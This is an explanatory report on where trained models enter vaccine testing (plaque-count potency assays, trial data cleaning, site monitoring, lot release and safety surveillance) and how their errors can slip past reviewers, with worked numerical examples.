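# AI-assisted analysis in vaccine testing: its hazards, and how results are checked and approved

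## How is a vaccine tested, and who approves each result?

Laboratory, clinical and manufacturing tests show whether a vaccine is safe, whether it prevents disease, and whether each factory batch matches the last. Testing starts years before a vaccine is licensed and continues for as long as it is in use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses vaccines. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates most of them, and the European Commission grants the authorisation. Many people and bodies must check or approve a test result before anyone acts on it, and together they make up its oversight chain.

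Trained computer models now do some of the work along that chain. AI-assisted analysis means any step from raw data to a reported result in which a trained model reads, classifies, computes or drafts. To show where such steps can occur, this section follows an invented vaccine from start to finish through four kinds of test. The vaccine is a live, weakened virus, given as a single injection against a respiratory infection.

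| Test | Raw data | What comes out | Who checks or approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assays | Photographs of test plates, instrument readings | A strength in units; pass or fail | Analyst, second reviewer, the manufacturer's quality unit |
| Clinical trials | Swab results, blood samples, symptom diaries | A percentage of disease prevented; counts of side effects | The sponsor's statistician, an independent monitoring board, then the regulator, sometimes with an advisory committee |
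| Tests of each lot | Assay results, production records | Release or rejection | The quality unit (in the EU also a "Qualified Person"), then FDA or a national control laboratory |
| Surveillance after licensing | Reports of suspected side effects, health records | A warning that merits investigation, or none | The company's safety staff, then regulators and their committees |

### Laboratory assays

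In early work on vaccines for the EU, companies study the components, the finished formulation and the manufacturing process, and use cells or animals to see whether the vaccine triggers an immune response, according to EMA's *COVID-19 vaccines*. One assay, or laboratory measurement of a substance's properties, is used throughout a product's life. This potency assay tests how strongly a lot produces its intended biological effect. Under US law, potency is a form of strength, which a manufacturer can express in units by reference to a standard (*Definitions*, in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations).

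Laboratories commonly measure the potency of a live-virus vaccine by counting plaques. An analyst dilutes the vaccine, spreads a measured volume over a layer of living cells and waits. Each infectious particle kills the cells around it and leaves a clear spot called a plaque. Suppose the analyst dilutes the example vaccine 100,000-fold, applies 0.1 millilitre and counts 33 plaques. The potency is 33 × 100,000 ÷ 0.1, or 33 million infectious units per millilitre, so each plaque represents 1 million units per millilitre. If the specification sets a minimum of 30 million, the sample passes. In practice, laboratories average several plates but use the same calculation.

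The US manufacturing rules in the eCFR require a complete record, including graphs and calculations, of each test that decides whether a product meets its specification. The person who performed the test signs or initials the record. A second person then signs to show that they reviewed the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance. EU manufacturing rules support the same second-person review, according to an article at Chromatography Online. FDA has allowed a check by one person for some automated manufacturing steps, but R&D World reports that it declined to extend that exception to laboratory work. FDA reasoned that a person still starts the test and makes sure the equipment works, so a second person should still review the records.

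The quality unit sits above both of them. Under eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, this part of the manufacturer has the legal duty to approve or reject the product and every procedure or specification that affects its identity, strength, quality or purity. A laboratory cannot repeat a failed test until it passes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), every result counts unless the manufacturer establishes that the test was invalid for causes unrelated to the product.

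### Clinical trials

A vaccine goes through three phases of trials in people before licensing. According to EMA, phase I enrols roughly 20 to 100 healthy volunteers and studies safety, dose and immune response. *Past, present, and future of Phase 3 vaccine trial design* (Janani, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) describes phase I trials with fewer than 20. Phase II enrols several hundred people and compares doses and common side effects. Phase III enrols thousands and tests whether the vaccine prevents disease.

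In the example, 20,000 volunteers join phase III. The trial randomly assigns half of them to the vaccine and half to a control group that gets a placebo, or dummy injection. The trial is blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the staff who assess them know who got which. Without blinding, a doctor who knew that a coughing volunteer had received the placebo might be more likely to swab her. Unblinding means revealing who got which injection, whether deliberately or not.

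The endpoint is the outcome the trial counts. Here it is a fever or cough at least two weeks after the injection, together with a swab that tests positive for the virus. Many events are harder to classify, for example because a swab is missing or a fever has another likely cause. In a process called adjudication, reviewers who do not know which injection the person received decide whether the event meets the definition.

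The swab test makes errors of its own, and two figures describe them. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects. If 100 infected people take the test and 90 get a positive result, sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out, so 990 negatives among 1,000 uninfected people make a specificity of 99%. The same pair of figures describes an AI model that sorts events into cases and non-cases. (The manufacturing rules use both words too, but about laboratory methods, where "sensitivity" usually concerns how small an amount a method can pick up.)

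Vaccine efficacy is one minus the ratio of the risk of disease in the vaccine group to the risk in the control group. Say 2.0% of the controls fall ill and 0.4% of the vaccinees do:

efficacy = 1 − (0.4% ÷ 2.0%) = 1 − 0.2 = 80%.

The vaccine prevented four of every five cases that would have occurred among the vaccinated, and 0.4% of vaccinated people fell ill, not 20%.

The 80% estimate is more reliable when it is based on more cases. With 10,000 people in each group, there are 200 cases among controls and 40 among vaccinated people, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 86%. Over many repeated trials, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. With only 1,000 people in each group, the same percentages would mean 20 cases and 4, and the interval would widen to about 42% to 93%. Since most volunteers never catch the disease,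 a vaccine trial has to be very large to collect a few dozen cases, and each case can noticeably change the estimate.

The sponsor, usually the company that developed the vaccine, employs or hires the statistician who calculates the result, following a plan that the team fixes before learning which participants received the vaccine. The plan may allow interim analyses, which are looks at the data during the trial. Each extra look increases the risk of a false success by chance, so the plan requires stronger evidence at each look than a single final test would. The usual measure is the P-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the vaccine did nothing. Janani and colleagues describe a trial with two interim looks and a final one, which reaches a P-value of 0.018 at the second look. The trial would continue under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which sets a threshold of 0.0151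 at that look, but would stop and be declared a success under the Pocock rule, which sets it at 0.021. Because the same data can lead to different outcomes, there is good reason to choose the rule before anyone sees them. A monitoring board, independent of the sponsor, sees the unblinded interim data and advises whether to continue.

The sponsor then sends everything to the regulator. In the United States, FDA decides whether to license the vaccine. It may first consult an outside advisory committee, whose vote is not binding. In the EU, EMA's expert committees have up to 210 active days under EU law to evaluate the application. If the benefits outweigh the risks, the committee for human medicines recommends authorisation, which the European Commission can then grant. Recommending who should get the vaccine is a separate step. In Germany, a standing committee on vaccination does this, according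 to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the national vaccine regulator.

### Tests of each lot

A trial tests only the doses its volunteers received, and every later dose comes from a lot that no trial tested. The eCFR defines a lot as a batch, or an identified portion of one, that has uniform character and quality within specified limits. Lot release is the decision that a lot meets its specifications and may be distributed.

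The manufacturer first decides whether to release a new lot. It repeats the plaque count on the lot and tests it for sterility and other properties. Its quality unit must review and approve all the production and control records before the lot leaves. In the EU, a Qualified Person, a specialist at the manufacturer or importer, must also sign to certify that each lot complies with good manufacturing practice and the product's authorisation (European Commission, *Annex 16*, 2015).

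An official check can follow, and the two systems differ here. For a US product subject to official release, FDA's *Lot Release* sets out what the manufacturer must send for every lot: a protocol containing the agreed tests, the results, and generally samples. The manufacturer then waits for an answer, which FDA aims to give within 30 business days, though no rule sets a deadline. Under FDA's staff procedure, *SOPP 8408.3* (2019), reviewers compare the protocol with the approved tests and specifications, agency laboratories test samples when the product's testing plan calls for it, and an official with signing authority signs the release. If the plan does not call for testing, FDA can release the lot after reviewing only the documents.

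Some products can be distributed without waiting for FDA to release each lot. The 2019 procedure lists some of these as exempt and others as under a "surveillance plan" (unrelated to monitoring side effects), which requires their makers to submit a selection of lots. A manufacturer usually needs a good record to get that status, and can lose it. *CBER's Lot Release System*, an FDA talk from about 2010, describes a company that had trouble controlling moisture in an exempt product. FDA put the product back on lot release for a couple of years.

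An EU member state may require an official test of a vaccine batch but does not have to, according to *Human Biologicals (OCABR)* from EDQM, the Council of Europe directorate that coordinates the laboratories. Where a state does require one, an independent public laboratory has 60 days to critically review the manufacturer's protocol and test samples under EDQM's *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024). EMA says such a laboratory checks every batch of the vaccines used in public immunisation programmes.

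The other member states must accept the resulting certificate. In *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*, Milne (2025) summarizes the principle as one batch, one round of testing and one certificate. FDA said in its talk that US regulations, by contrast, did not let it delegate a release to another country's regulator. A batch of the example vaccine sold in both markets could thus face one official review in the United States and another in Europe, and only the European review would routinely include laboratory tests.

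### Surveillance after licensing

Some harms are too rare for any trial to find. Suppose the example vaccine causes a serious reaction in one person in 100,000. The chance of seeing even one case among the 10,000 vaccinated volunteers is below 10%. Once five million people have been vaccinated, the expected number of cases is 50.

The raw data at this stage are reports of suspected side effects, collected in national and international databases, along with health records and follow-up studies. These data come from everyday use, without random assignment, and many of the illnesses would have happened without the vaccine. The first result is a safety signal, a pattern in the reports that merits investigation but does not show that the vaccine was the cause. The company must look for signals and report on them. During the pandemic, for instance, EMA asked makers of COVID-19 vaccines for monthly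 safety summaries for at least six months after authorisation. Regulators assess the evidence and decide how to respond, such as by adding a warning or requesting a further study. This stage also provides figures for effectiveness, the protection people get in everyday use, as distinct from the efficacy that the trial measured.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

"AI" covers rather different tools in this work, and they fail in different ways.

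A classifier takes a fixed kind of input, such as a plate photograph or a row of trial data, and returns a label or a number. A plaque counter, for example, takes a plate photograph and returns a count. Once its developers stop changing it, it will normally give the same count for the same photograph, and a laboratory can measure its errors on plates with known counts.

A language model learns from large amounts of text and generates text or code. It could summarise a volunteer's hospital notes or write the program that calculates efficacy. Its output can vary when the same request is repeated, and fluent text or code that runs without error messages may still be wrong.

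An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a code interpreter. If asked to calculate efficacy from the trial data, it might open the files, write a program, run it, fix an error and draft the results table. Along the way it makes choices that the finished table may not show, such as dropping every participant with a missing date so that the program will run.

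### Why an early error can look like a settled fact

If six of the 33 plaques counted on the earlier plate were air bubbles that a classifier had mistaken for plaques, the true count is 27, the true potency is 27 million units, and the lot should fail. The software still records 33, and the calculation from that count is correct. The analyst or the second reviewer may spot the bubbles if they open the photograph. If both only compare the recorded count with the calculation, they will find no discrepancy. The lot's protocol will then list a result of 33 million units, a minimum of 30 million and a pass, with nothing to show the next reader that bubbles were counted.

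Later approvers work largely from lines like that one. FDA defines the lot release protocol as the manufacturer's summary document. Its reviewers do find mistakes. According to the talk of about 2010, they have found transcription errors and even discovered that a manufacturer had used a whole new test method. But checking for transcription errors won't catch a wrong reading that someone copied correctly. Europe's Qualified Person also has to rely on the company's quality system, because no one could certify batches at commercial scale by recounting plates. Annex 16 accepts this reliance but calls for continuing assurance that it is well founded.

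If three reviewers each miss one error in ten, and all three examine the photograph independently, an error gets past them one time in 1,000. If the second and third reviewers see only the number that the first one passed, an error gets past all three one time in ten, so the second and third signatures add nothing. Actual reviews fall somewhere between these extremes.

Confirmatory testing is the strongest protection here because the control laboratory tests the vaccine itself. If it grows its own plates, it has a real chance of finding 27 million units where the manufacturer reported 33 million, provided that it does not count them with the same faulty software. A trial result cannot be remeasured this way. A regulator can rerun the statistician's program on the submitted data and get the same 80%. But if a model had classified one volunteer's fever as an ordinary cold, and the case never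 reached the adjudicators, the rerun would not reveal the missing case. Someone would have to check that volunteer's original record to find it, and the 80% result would give them no reason to do so.

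## Where is AI used in vaccine testing now?

Vaccine companies already use trained models to check data from trial sites. There is less evidence that they use them in the other steps between a raw measurement and a licence. Some companies have run pilots, but for many uses the only public evidence is that somebody discussed the idea with a regulator.

### Uses that companies have raised with regulators

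EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists AI uses that companies and other applicants brought to European regulators, mostly in 2024 and 2025. Many came up in early meetings, where companies can learn whether regulators are likely to accept an idea. EMA often describes a tool as "used or explored", which could mean a working system or only a plan, so the list doesn't show how many tools are in use. No entry names a vaccine, and most mark the tool as confidential. The only two entries that name a tool concern slides of human tissue. One of these tools, AIM-NASH, scores liver biopsies. In April 2025, EMA published a qualification opinion on it, which is a formal view of a method for a stated use.

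Several of the other uses would be important in vaccine testing. For clinical trials, the list includes software that scores images and videos to assess endpoints, and a model that automatically adjudicates events such as cardiovascular deaths. For manufacturing, it includes automated visual inspection. For use after licensing, it includes models that extract details from reports of harm, assign standard medical terms and draft the case narrative. Pfizer's *Pioneering the Future of Healthcare* dates the company's use of AI in drug safety monitoring to 2014. Companies have also brought up using generative AI to draft submissions and answer regulators' questions.

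One manufacturing entry describes machine learning that predicts how stable a product will be in storage, using its characteristics and first lot-release results but no long-term stability data. If the example vaccine leaves the factory at 33 million units per millilitre and must contain at least 30 million, a predicted loss of 1 million a year allows a shelf life of three years. But if the true loss is 2 million a year, lots will fall below the minimum after 18 months, while they are still in clinics' refrigerators.

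Vaccines Europe's *Summary report PDA Shaping the Future of Vaccines Workshop* (2026) describes GSK's examples of end-of-shelf-life prediction for vaccines, and of dose selection for phase II and III trials using digital twins, which are computer replicas of a real system. The shelf-life work used quantitative systems pharmacology, which simulates the body's response with equations and doesn't have to involve a trained model, so whether it counts as AI depends on the definition. In *Empowering next-generation pharmaceutical development and quality assurance with AI*, O'Neill and Wang (2026) define AI as any computer system that emulates human intelligence, and on that broad definition they find many applications already in place in pharmaceutical manufacturing controls.

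GSK has also piloted a digital twin with Siemens and Atos. GSK's *Digital twin* describes it as a twin of vaccine manufacturing, but Fierce Pharma's *After triumphant pilot, GSK eyes 'digital twins' to fine-tune vaccine production, development* reports that it covered one adjuvant particle, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Sensors on the production line sent readings to the twin, which returned simulated advice to the control system. Elsewhere, GSK says AI models already help its teams predict how vaccines and medicines will perform during manufacture.

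### How monitoring software compares trial sites

The best-documented use in vaccine trials is monitoring. Sponsors traditionally sent staff to every site to compare the reported data with the original patient records. Under risk-based monitoring, they focus on the sites and data where problems seem most likely, and software helps them choose. Two Pfizer managers, Demetris Zambas and Lynne Cesario, describe the company's approach in an interview in Vaccine Insights' *Bioinformatics and AI/ML tools to streamline vaccine discovery, development, and manufacturing* (2026). Zambas says these tools suit vaccine trials because the trials are large and short. Thousands of people may enrol in a day, producing too much data for staff to review by hand.

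de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, explain how one widely used system compares sites. At regular intervals, often monthly, it gathers data from clinic forms, laboratories, patient diaries and wearable devices. It then runs between one and eight statistical tests on each variable, comparing each site with all the sites in the trial. A test might compare average blood pressure, for example. Each test produces a P-value, and a low one suggests that the site differs from the rest by more than chance. The system allows for some natural variation between sites.

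A site typically ends up with at least 500 P-values, and the software combines them into one number. It averages them on a logarithmic scale, gives less weight to tests that largely repeat one another, and works out an overall P-value for the site. The site's data inconsistency score is then

score = −log₁₀(overall P-value).

An overall P-value of 0.05 gives a score of 1.3, and 0.01 gives a score of 2. Sites that score above 1.3 count as at risk. By chance alone, the software could flag seven or eight of 150 sound sites, or more. De Viron and colleagues accept this because they would rather inspect too many sites than too few.

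The study team then has to find out what is wrong, if anything. In one illustration from de Viron and colleagues, patients at a site had an average temperature of 35.5 °C, against 36.9 °C across the trial. The team opened a "risk signal" to work with the site to investigate and correct any problem. When it closed the signal six months later, the averages were 36.3 °C and 37.0 °C, so the gap had halved. In the example vaccine trial, where a fever can qualify someone as a case, a thermometer that reads low would cause the trial to miss some cases.

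All of this is ordinary statistics. Pfizer also uses models trained on data from past trials to detect unusual patterns. According to Cesario, the models have been particularly effective on audit trails, the logs that show who entered or changed each item of data and when. A model might flag a large batch of entries made at an odd hour, or similar values repeated across many patients. Such patterns can point to fraud, but Cesario says they more often come from a faulty instrument or a misunderstanding of the protocol.

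Fraud does occur in clinical trials. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the sponsor of a phase III trial in a chronic disease became suspicious of one site because of the dates and times of diary entries for all 15 patients there. *CSM Case Study* (2025), from CluePoints, which sells monitoring software, describes a centre that manipulated rescreening samples to enrol ineligible patients.

CluePoints also supplied software for Pfizer's main COVID-19 vaccine trial. According to the company's press release, *Company wins prestigious accolade for contribution to Pfizer/BioNTech BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccine development* (2022), the trial had more than 40,000 participants at 150 sites and recruited 5,000 people a week. The monitoring team analysed the data every day and tracked key risk indicators, which are measures with set limits, such as how often a site completes a required procedure. In the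 release, CluePoints credits the software with helping the vaccine reach approval in record time, but gives no comparison to show how much it contributed.

Sites tend to improve after the software flags them. de Viron and colleagues studied 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials, 45 of them in infectious disease, and found that the score had fallen at 83% of the sites by the time the teams closed their investigations. Some of these scores would have fallen anyway, since unusually high scores often move back towards the average as more data arrive. In two older trials without central monitoring, the score fell at 56% of the sites that the software would have flagged. The gap between 83% and 56% is a better measure of benefit, but still a rough one. The 95% confidence interval for the 56% figure is 41% to 70%, neither older trial was in infectious disease, and all five authors have positions at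 CluePoints. A lower score also shows only that a site's data look more like those from other sites. In a later article, de Viron and Young (2024) stress that the study team must still investigate and correct the problems the tool finds.

Comparing sites cannot reveal an error they all share. In *A Data Anomaly Detection Tool for Site Selection at FDA*, Wang, Schuette and Kam report on FDA's experience with CluePoints software and warn that it will not detect an anomaly if all the data are spurious. They add that it works best with at least ten sites. If every site in the example trial sent its swabs to one laboratory, and that laboratory's software misread one positive in ten, no site would stand out.

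### How a model finds discrepancies and drafts queries

Pfizer now uses a tool called Smart Data Quality (formerly Smart Data Query) to clean trial data. The tool finds discrepancies in individual records and drafts queries, which are written requests for a trial site to explain or correct a record. For example, a volunteer's diary might show a fever on 3 March, while the trial database has no swab result for that week. Traditionally, a data manager would notice the gap while reading through listings and send the site a query.

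In *How Pfizer Used Intelligent Machines to Take on Clinical Data*, Proffitt (2021) reports on a Pfizer tool that finds conflicting entries in clinical data, as described by Prasanna Rao, then the company's head of AI and data science. The tool compares records of adverse events, laboratory results, doses, other medications, medical history and electronic diaries. It predicts which entries conflict and why, then drafts a query. Data managers and clinicians review each prediction and give it a thumbs up or down. Pfizer first built the tool for vaccine development and later adapted it to cancer trials.

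The company trained the model using language models for biomedical text, more than 100,000 adverse event terms from Pfizer's queries, and 30 past studies. One of the language models had learned from 30 million research articles. Rao said accuracy rose from a baseline of 70% to between 85% and 95%. The team kept false negatives below 1% by accepting more false alarms. But Rao counted a false negative only when the model made no prediction where a person had written a query, so an error that the data managers also overlooked would not count.

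A companion tool, Smart Medical Coder, suggests standard dictionary terms for the drugs and symptoms that trial sites describe in their own words. Cesario says both tools came into routine use during large efforts such as the COVID-19 vaccine trials, with a person reviewing their output. Zambas says regulators expect this review and worry less about operational uses like these than about AI that directly influences medical decisions.

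The published figures for the COVID-19 vaccine work all come from the companies involved. According to Pfizer's *mRNA and Artificial Intelligence for Advanced Vaccine Innovation* (2020), cleaning up trial data can take more than 30 days, but the data from this trial were ready for review 22 hours after the trial reached its target number of cases. Pfizer attributed the gain to "process and technology optimizations", including the new tool, so the tool's own share is unknown. Saama, the software company that developed the tool with Pfizer, gives figures in *When Every Day Counts* for an unnamed customer that was also racing to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. Saama reports that the customer reconciled 105 million data points in four months, saved more than 20,000 hours of work and took an average of 1.7 days to get from data capture to a query. These figures measure speed and volume, but not how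 many errors remained in the data.

Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025), in *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning*, counted errors, but used data on synthetic cancer patients and a different tool. Ten experienced reviewers spent 30 minutes searching for planted discrepancies with a spreadsheet, then 30 minutes on a similar dataset with help from a language model. Their error rate fell from 54.67% to 8.48%, and they correctly cleaned about six times as many records. All three authors work for the tool's maker. The reviewers used the spreadsheet first and practised on known discrepancies before the second session, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

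On its own, the model in that test found 97.5% of the discrepancies, and 77.2% of its flags were correct. For every 100 planted errors, it would miss two or three and raise about 29 false alarms. Someone has to reject those false alarms, or sites will waste time on them and may even "correct" an entry that was right. The pressure to save time works against careful review. Saama's *Smart Data Quality Fact Sheet* (2026) advertises three minutes to review and approve a drafted query, against 27 minutes to write one by hand, and lets a data manager approve a suggestion for many data points with one click. (The sheet's total for manual work doesn't add up: 2,615 queries at 27 minutes each would take about 1,177 hours, not 1,777.)

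### Which uses could change a decision?

Zambas says some companies use AI across their trial work, while others are running limited pilots or still testing whether the idea works. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development*, which summarizes a January 2026 meeting of trial specialists, describes gains in operational efficiency as real but "not at scale". The participants concluded that people cannot feasibly review every AI output, and proposed matching the amount of checking to the risk. They put document drafting in the lowest risk tier and any tool that directly affects how endpoints are determined in the highest.

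Even in a low-risk use, a mistake can affect a decision if nobody notices it. The last column of this table shows what an unnoticed mistake could mean for a vaccine.

| Use and current status | Input | Output | Who sees it next | Decision that a wrong output could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site comparison; in use in vaccine trials | Measurements, diary entries, audit trails | A list of unusual sites | The sponsor's study team | Participant: an ineligible person stays in the trial. Licence: bad data remain in the result |
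| Query drafting; in use in vaccine trials | Records from several trial databases | A suspected discrepancy and a draft query | A data manager, then the site | Licence: a possible case goes uncounted |
| Medical coding; in use in vaccine trials | A site's description of a drug or symptom | A suggested dictionary term | A medical coder | Licence: a side effect looks rarer than it is |
| Endpoint assessment and adjudication; discussed for other medicines | Images, videos, medical records | A score, or a decision that an event counts | Adjudicators or the sponsor's statistician | Licence: the efficacy estimate changes |
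| Assay reading; discussed for cell-based products | Images of cells | A count or classification | The analyst and second reviewer | Lot: a weak lot passes or a good one fails |
| Visual inspection; discussed, no vaccine named | Images of filled containers | Accept or reject | Production staff, then the quality unit | Lot: a defective container reaches a clinic |
| Stability prediction; GSK has shown vaccine examples | Product characteristics, early test results | Expected strength at a later date | The manufacturer's scientists, then the regulator | Lot and licence: the shelf life is too long |
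| Digital twin of production; piloted for a vaccine adjuvant | Sensor readings | Simulated advice on the process | The production control system | Lot: poor settings spoil a batch |
| Case-report handling; "used or explored", no vaccine named | Reports of suspected side effects | Coded terms and a draft narrative | The company's safety staff | Licence: a needed warning comes late |
| Drafting of submissions; "used or explored", no vaccine named | Study results and technical documents | Draft text, or answers to a regulator's questions | The company's regulatory staff, then the regulator | Licence: the regulator relies on a wrong figure |

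## How can an AI reading of a laboratory test be wrong?

Software that reads a plaque assay takes a photograph of a plate and returns a pass or a fail. To do this, it has to find the wells, mark the plaques in each one, count them, and convert the count into a titre, which is the concentration of infectious virus in the sample. Each step can introduce a different kind of error.

In *End-to-end plaque counting and virus titration from laboratory plate images*, Moris, Costábile and colleagues (2026) tested software that counts plaques and calculates the titre from plate photographs. They photographed plates of Mayaro virus and Coxsackievirus B3 with a smartphone and added public photographs of vaccinia virus plates. They compared the software's counts with manual counts on 39 plates they had not used in training. None of the samples came from a vaccine lot, but a laboratory would use the same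 steps to test one.

### From photograph to titre

The software first finds the wells, then uses each well's row and column to look up the sample's dilution. It found 98% to 99% of the wells. Those it missed were almost transparent, with little stain and no visible plaques. Moris and colleagues consider these misses harmless because such wells don't contribute to the titre, but this is true only if the software still gives the remaining wells their correct positions. On the smartphone plates, each dilution was ten times the one before, so mistaking a well for its neighbour could make the titre wrong by a factor of ten.

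A second model then estimates, for every pixel, the probability that it belongs to a plaque. The software groups the likely pixels into spots, tries to split spots that look like several joined plaques, and discards any spot smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. If these thresholds are too lenient, the software counts debris as plaques, and if they are too strict, it drops small plaques that an analyst would have counted. Moris and colleagues report that, in wells with no plaques, the false-positive rate was 74% for the Mayaro and Coxsackievirus plates and 50% for vaccinia.

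One false plaque makes little difference in a well that has many real ones. In the invented vaccine from the first section, the analyst counted 33 plaques at a 100,000-fold dilution, so an extra one would raise the calculated potency by 3%. Suppose the plate also has a well at a 10-million-fold dilution, where 0.33 plaques are expected. If the software finds one false plaque there and calculates the titre from that well alone, the result is 1 × 10,000,000 ÷ 0.1, or 100 million units per millilitre, three times the true value.

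Laboratories guard against this by using only wells with a reasonable number of plaques. *Fully automated high-throughput immuno-µPlaque assay for live-attenuated tetravalent dengue vaccine development* (Wang, Troutman and colleagues, 2024) describes a robotic potency assay that Merck built for an experimental vaccine against the four types of dengue virus, and gives 5 to 199 plaques per well as the range for accurate counting. The assay uses conventional counting software, with a deep-learning version in development, but it has the same problem with thresholds. The software ignores objects below a size limit, and when all four dengue types grow in the same well, some plaques stay too small to be counted. In a test of four growing conditions for one dengue type, the automated counts differed significantly from the manual counts in two of the conditions. Merck chose the condition in which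 the counts agreed best.

Software also undercounts when plaques in a crowded well grow into one another, because it can't detect the borders between them and counts several as one. In one well, Moris and colleagues' software counted 87 plaques where people had marked 121. In a very dense vaccinia well, it counted 477 out of 1,111. Analysts struggle with crowded wells too and often exclude them. But an exclusion rule based on the software's count can fail. If the limit is 199 and the software counts 260 merged plaques as 190, the well stays in and the lot looks weaker than it is.

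The same error can distort a trial's antibody results. In a neutralisation assay, an analyst mixes a volunteer's diluted serum with a fixed amount of virus, pours the mixture over cells, and checks whether the serum has reduced the number of plaques by enough, often half, compared with a well without serum. Suppose the serum-free well has 121 plaques and the serum well has 50, a 59% reduction. If the software counts only 87 plaques in the crowded serum-free well but all 50 in the other, the reduction appears to be 43%, and the sample misses a 50% threshold.

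The model learns what a plaque looks like from images that people have marked by hand. If one technician marked them all and always counted two touching plaques as one, the model would learn to do the same. Its counts would then agree closely with the technician's, so comparing them would not reveal the error. In Moris and colleagues' study, four experts counted two of the plates and disagreed more with one another as the plaques became denser. The software also marked small plaques that the experts did not mark consistently, and it isn't obvious whether the software or the experts were right.

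The training images also limit which plates the software can read reliably. Moris and colleagues left some very crowded Mayaro and Coxsackievirus images out of training because nobody could mark them accurately, so the model had fewer examples of the kind of well it counts worst. The training images included all three viruses used in the test and came from the same two collections as the test plates, so the results don't show how well the model would read a new vaccine strain grown on an unfamiliar cell line.

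Readings can shift over time, even on a familiar assay. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a paper from the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, warns of data drift, in which a model's performance changes because new data differ from the training data. If a laboratory replaced its camera or opened a new batch of stain, faint spots that were once just below the threshold could end up just above it, and every lot tested after the change would read a little high.

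### Why close agreement can hide a bias

Studies of automated counting usually report its correlation with manual counting. A correlation near 1 means the two sets of counts rise and fall together, but one can still be consistently higher than the other. In *Optimizing Colocalized Cell Counting Using Automated and Semiautomated Methods*, a study of immune cells in tissue, automated and manual counts correlated strongly, with R² values between 0.78 and 0.995. Yet the automated method counted 82 cells on average, compared with 32 by hand.

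Moris and colleagues report a correlation between the counts of 0.98 for Mayaro and Coxsackievirus in their results (0.92 in their abstract) and 0.88 for vaccinia. The differences between the counts are more informative. For Mayaro and Coxsackievirus, the software counted 0.76 plaques too many on average, and in most wells its count was between 10 too low and 11 too high. For vaccinia, it counted 36 too few on average, and in most wells its count was between 252 too low and 179 too high.

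For the Mayaro and Coxsackievirus wells, they also converted the counts to titres. The software's titres were 0.06 higher on average than the manual ones, with limits of 0.31 below and 0.44 above. These figures are presumably in log units (powers of ten), which laboratories usually use for titres. If so, the software's titre for a single well could be from half to nearly three times the manual one.

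Some studies set a very loose standard for a correct count. *High-throughput methods leveraging robotics and computer vision*, a study on developing treatments from viruses that attack bacteria, treated a count as accurate if it was within a factor of ten. It compared 768 automated counts with those of two analysts, and a third analyst reviewed the 53 samples with the largest disagreements. The study rated the software, which used conventional image processing, as accurate in 99.5% of samples and the two analysts in 94.4% and 97.1%. These percentages only work out if every sample without a large disagreement counted as accurate. A vaccine laboratory that has to tell 27 million units from 33 million could not rely on such a loose standard.

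Results for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections, are closer to what vaccine trials need. *Advances in Detection Methods for Human Respiratory Syncytial Virus Neutralizing Antibodies* describes an automated neutralisation test whose results had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with those of the plaque test. The automated results varied by 4% to 7% within a run and 6% to 10% between runs. *Immuno-Colorimetric Neutralization Test* describes an automated RSV plaque counter that gave antibody titres within twofold of those from manual counting. A twofold difference may be tolerable when a trial compares antibody levels in large groups, but it is far too large for deciding whether to pass a vaccine lot that is just above its minimum potency.

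### Accuracy, precision, linearity and range

Before relying on an assay, a laboratory validates it by measuring several properties separately. The table shows four of these properties for Merck's dengue assay, using figures from Wang and colleagues.

| Property | What it means | Merck's automated dengue assay |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close the results are, on average, to the true or accepted value | Titres matched the manual assay for one dengue type and were 1.4 to 1.9 times lower for the other three |
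| Precision | How closely repeated results agree | A control sample varied with a standard deviation of about 0.08 to 0.14 log units over nine months |
| Linearity | Whether the result rises in proportion to the amount of virus | Titres rose in step with those of the manual assay, with slopes of 0.91 to 1.07 |
| Range | The span of values over which the other three are acceptable | Above 2,000 units per millilitre |

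An assay can be precise and linear without being accurate. For dengue type 4, the slope of the automated assay against the manual one was 1.01, almost perfect, but the automated titres were about half as high. Wang and colleagues had expected some difference because the automated assay uses smaller wells and a shorter incubation. A constant offset is manageable if the manufacturer sets the potency limit with the same assay it uses to test lots. An offset that appears after the limit is set is a problem, for example when a model replaces the analyst who did the counting.

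Testing linearity can also reveal merged plaques. The software found 43% of the plaques in the dense vaccinia well, but 92% (106 of 115) in a sparser one. If an analyst diluted the dense sample tenfold and the software then found about 92% of the plaques, the titre calculated for the same sample would more than double.

### Why repeating a biased test can make things worse

Suppose a lot must have a potency of at least 4.0 log units, which is 10,000 units per dose. Its true potency is 3.95, or about 8,900 units, so it should fail. The assay has a standard deviation of 0.1 log units.

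Unbiased readings scatter around 3.95. The limit is half a standard deviation higher, so 31% of readings will reach it by chance. If the software counts about 26% too many plaques, it adds 0.1 log units to every result, so the readings scatter around 4.05 and 69% of them pass.

A laboratory might try to resolve this by averaging several readings. With three readings, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.1 ÷ √3, or 0.058.

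| Readings averaged | Chance that the weak lot passes, no bias | Chance that it passes, readings 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 3 | 19% | 81% |
| 10 | 6% | 94% |

Averaging reduces random error, so the result moves closer to the value the readings scatter around, which is the true potency if the readings are unbiased. Averaging therefore makes a weak lot more likely to fail when there is no bias, but more likely to pass when an upward bias puts that value above the limit. Using different analysts or plates for the replicates doesn't help if the same software reads them all with the same bias. A downward bias makes the manufacturer throw away good lots.

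The numbers in this example are realistic. Merck's assay has a standard deviation close to 0.1 for three of the four dengue types. If the average difference of 0.06 that Moris and colleagues found is in log units, a bias of that size would raise the weak lot's chance of passing on a single reading from 31% to 54%.

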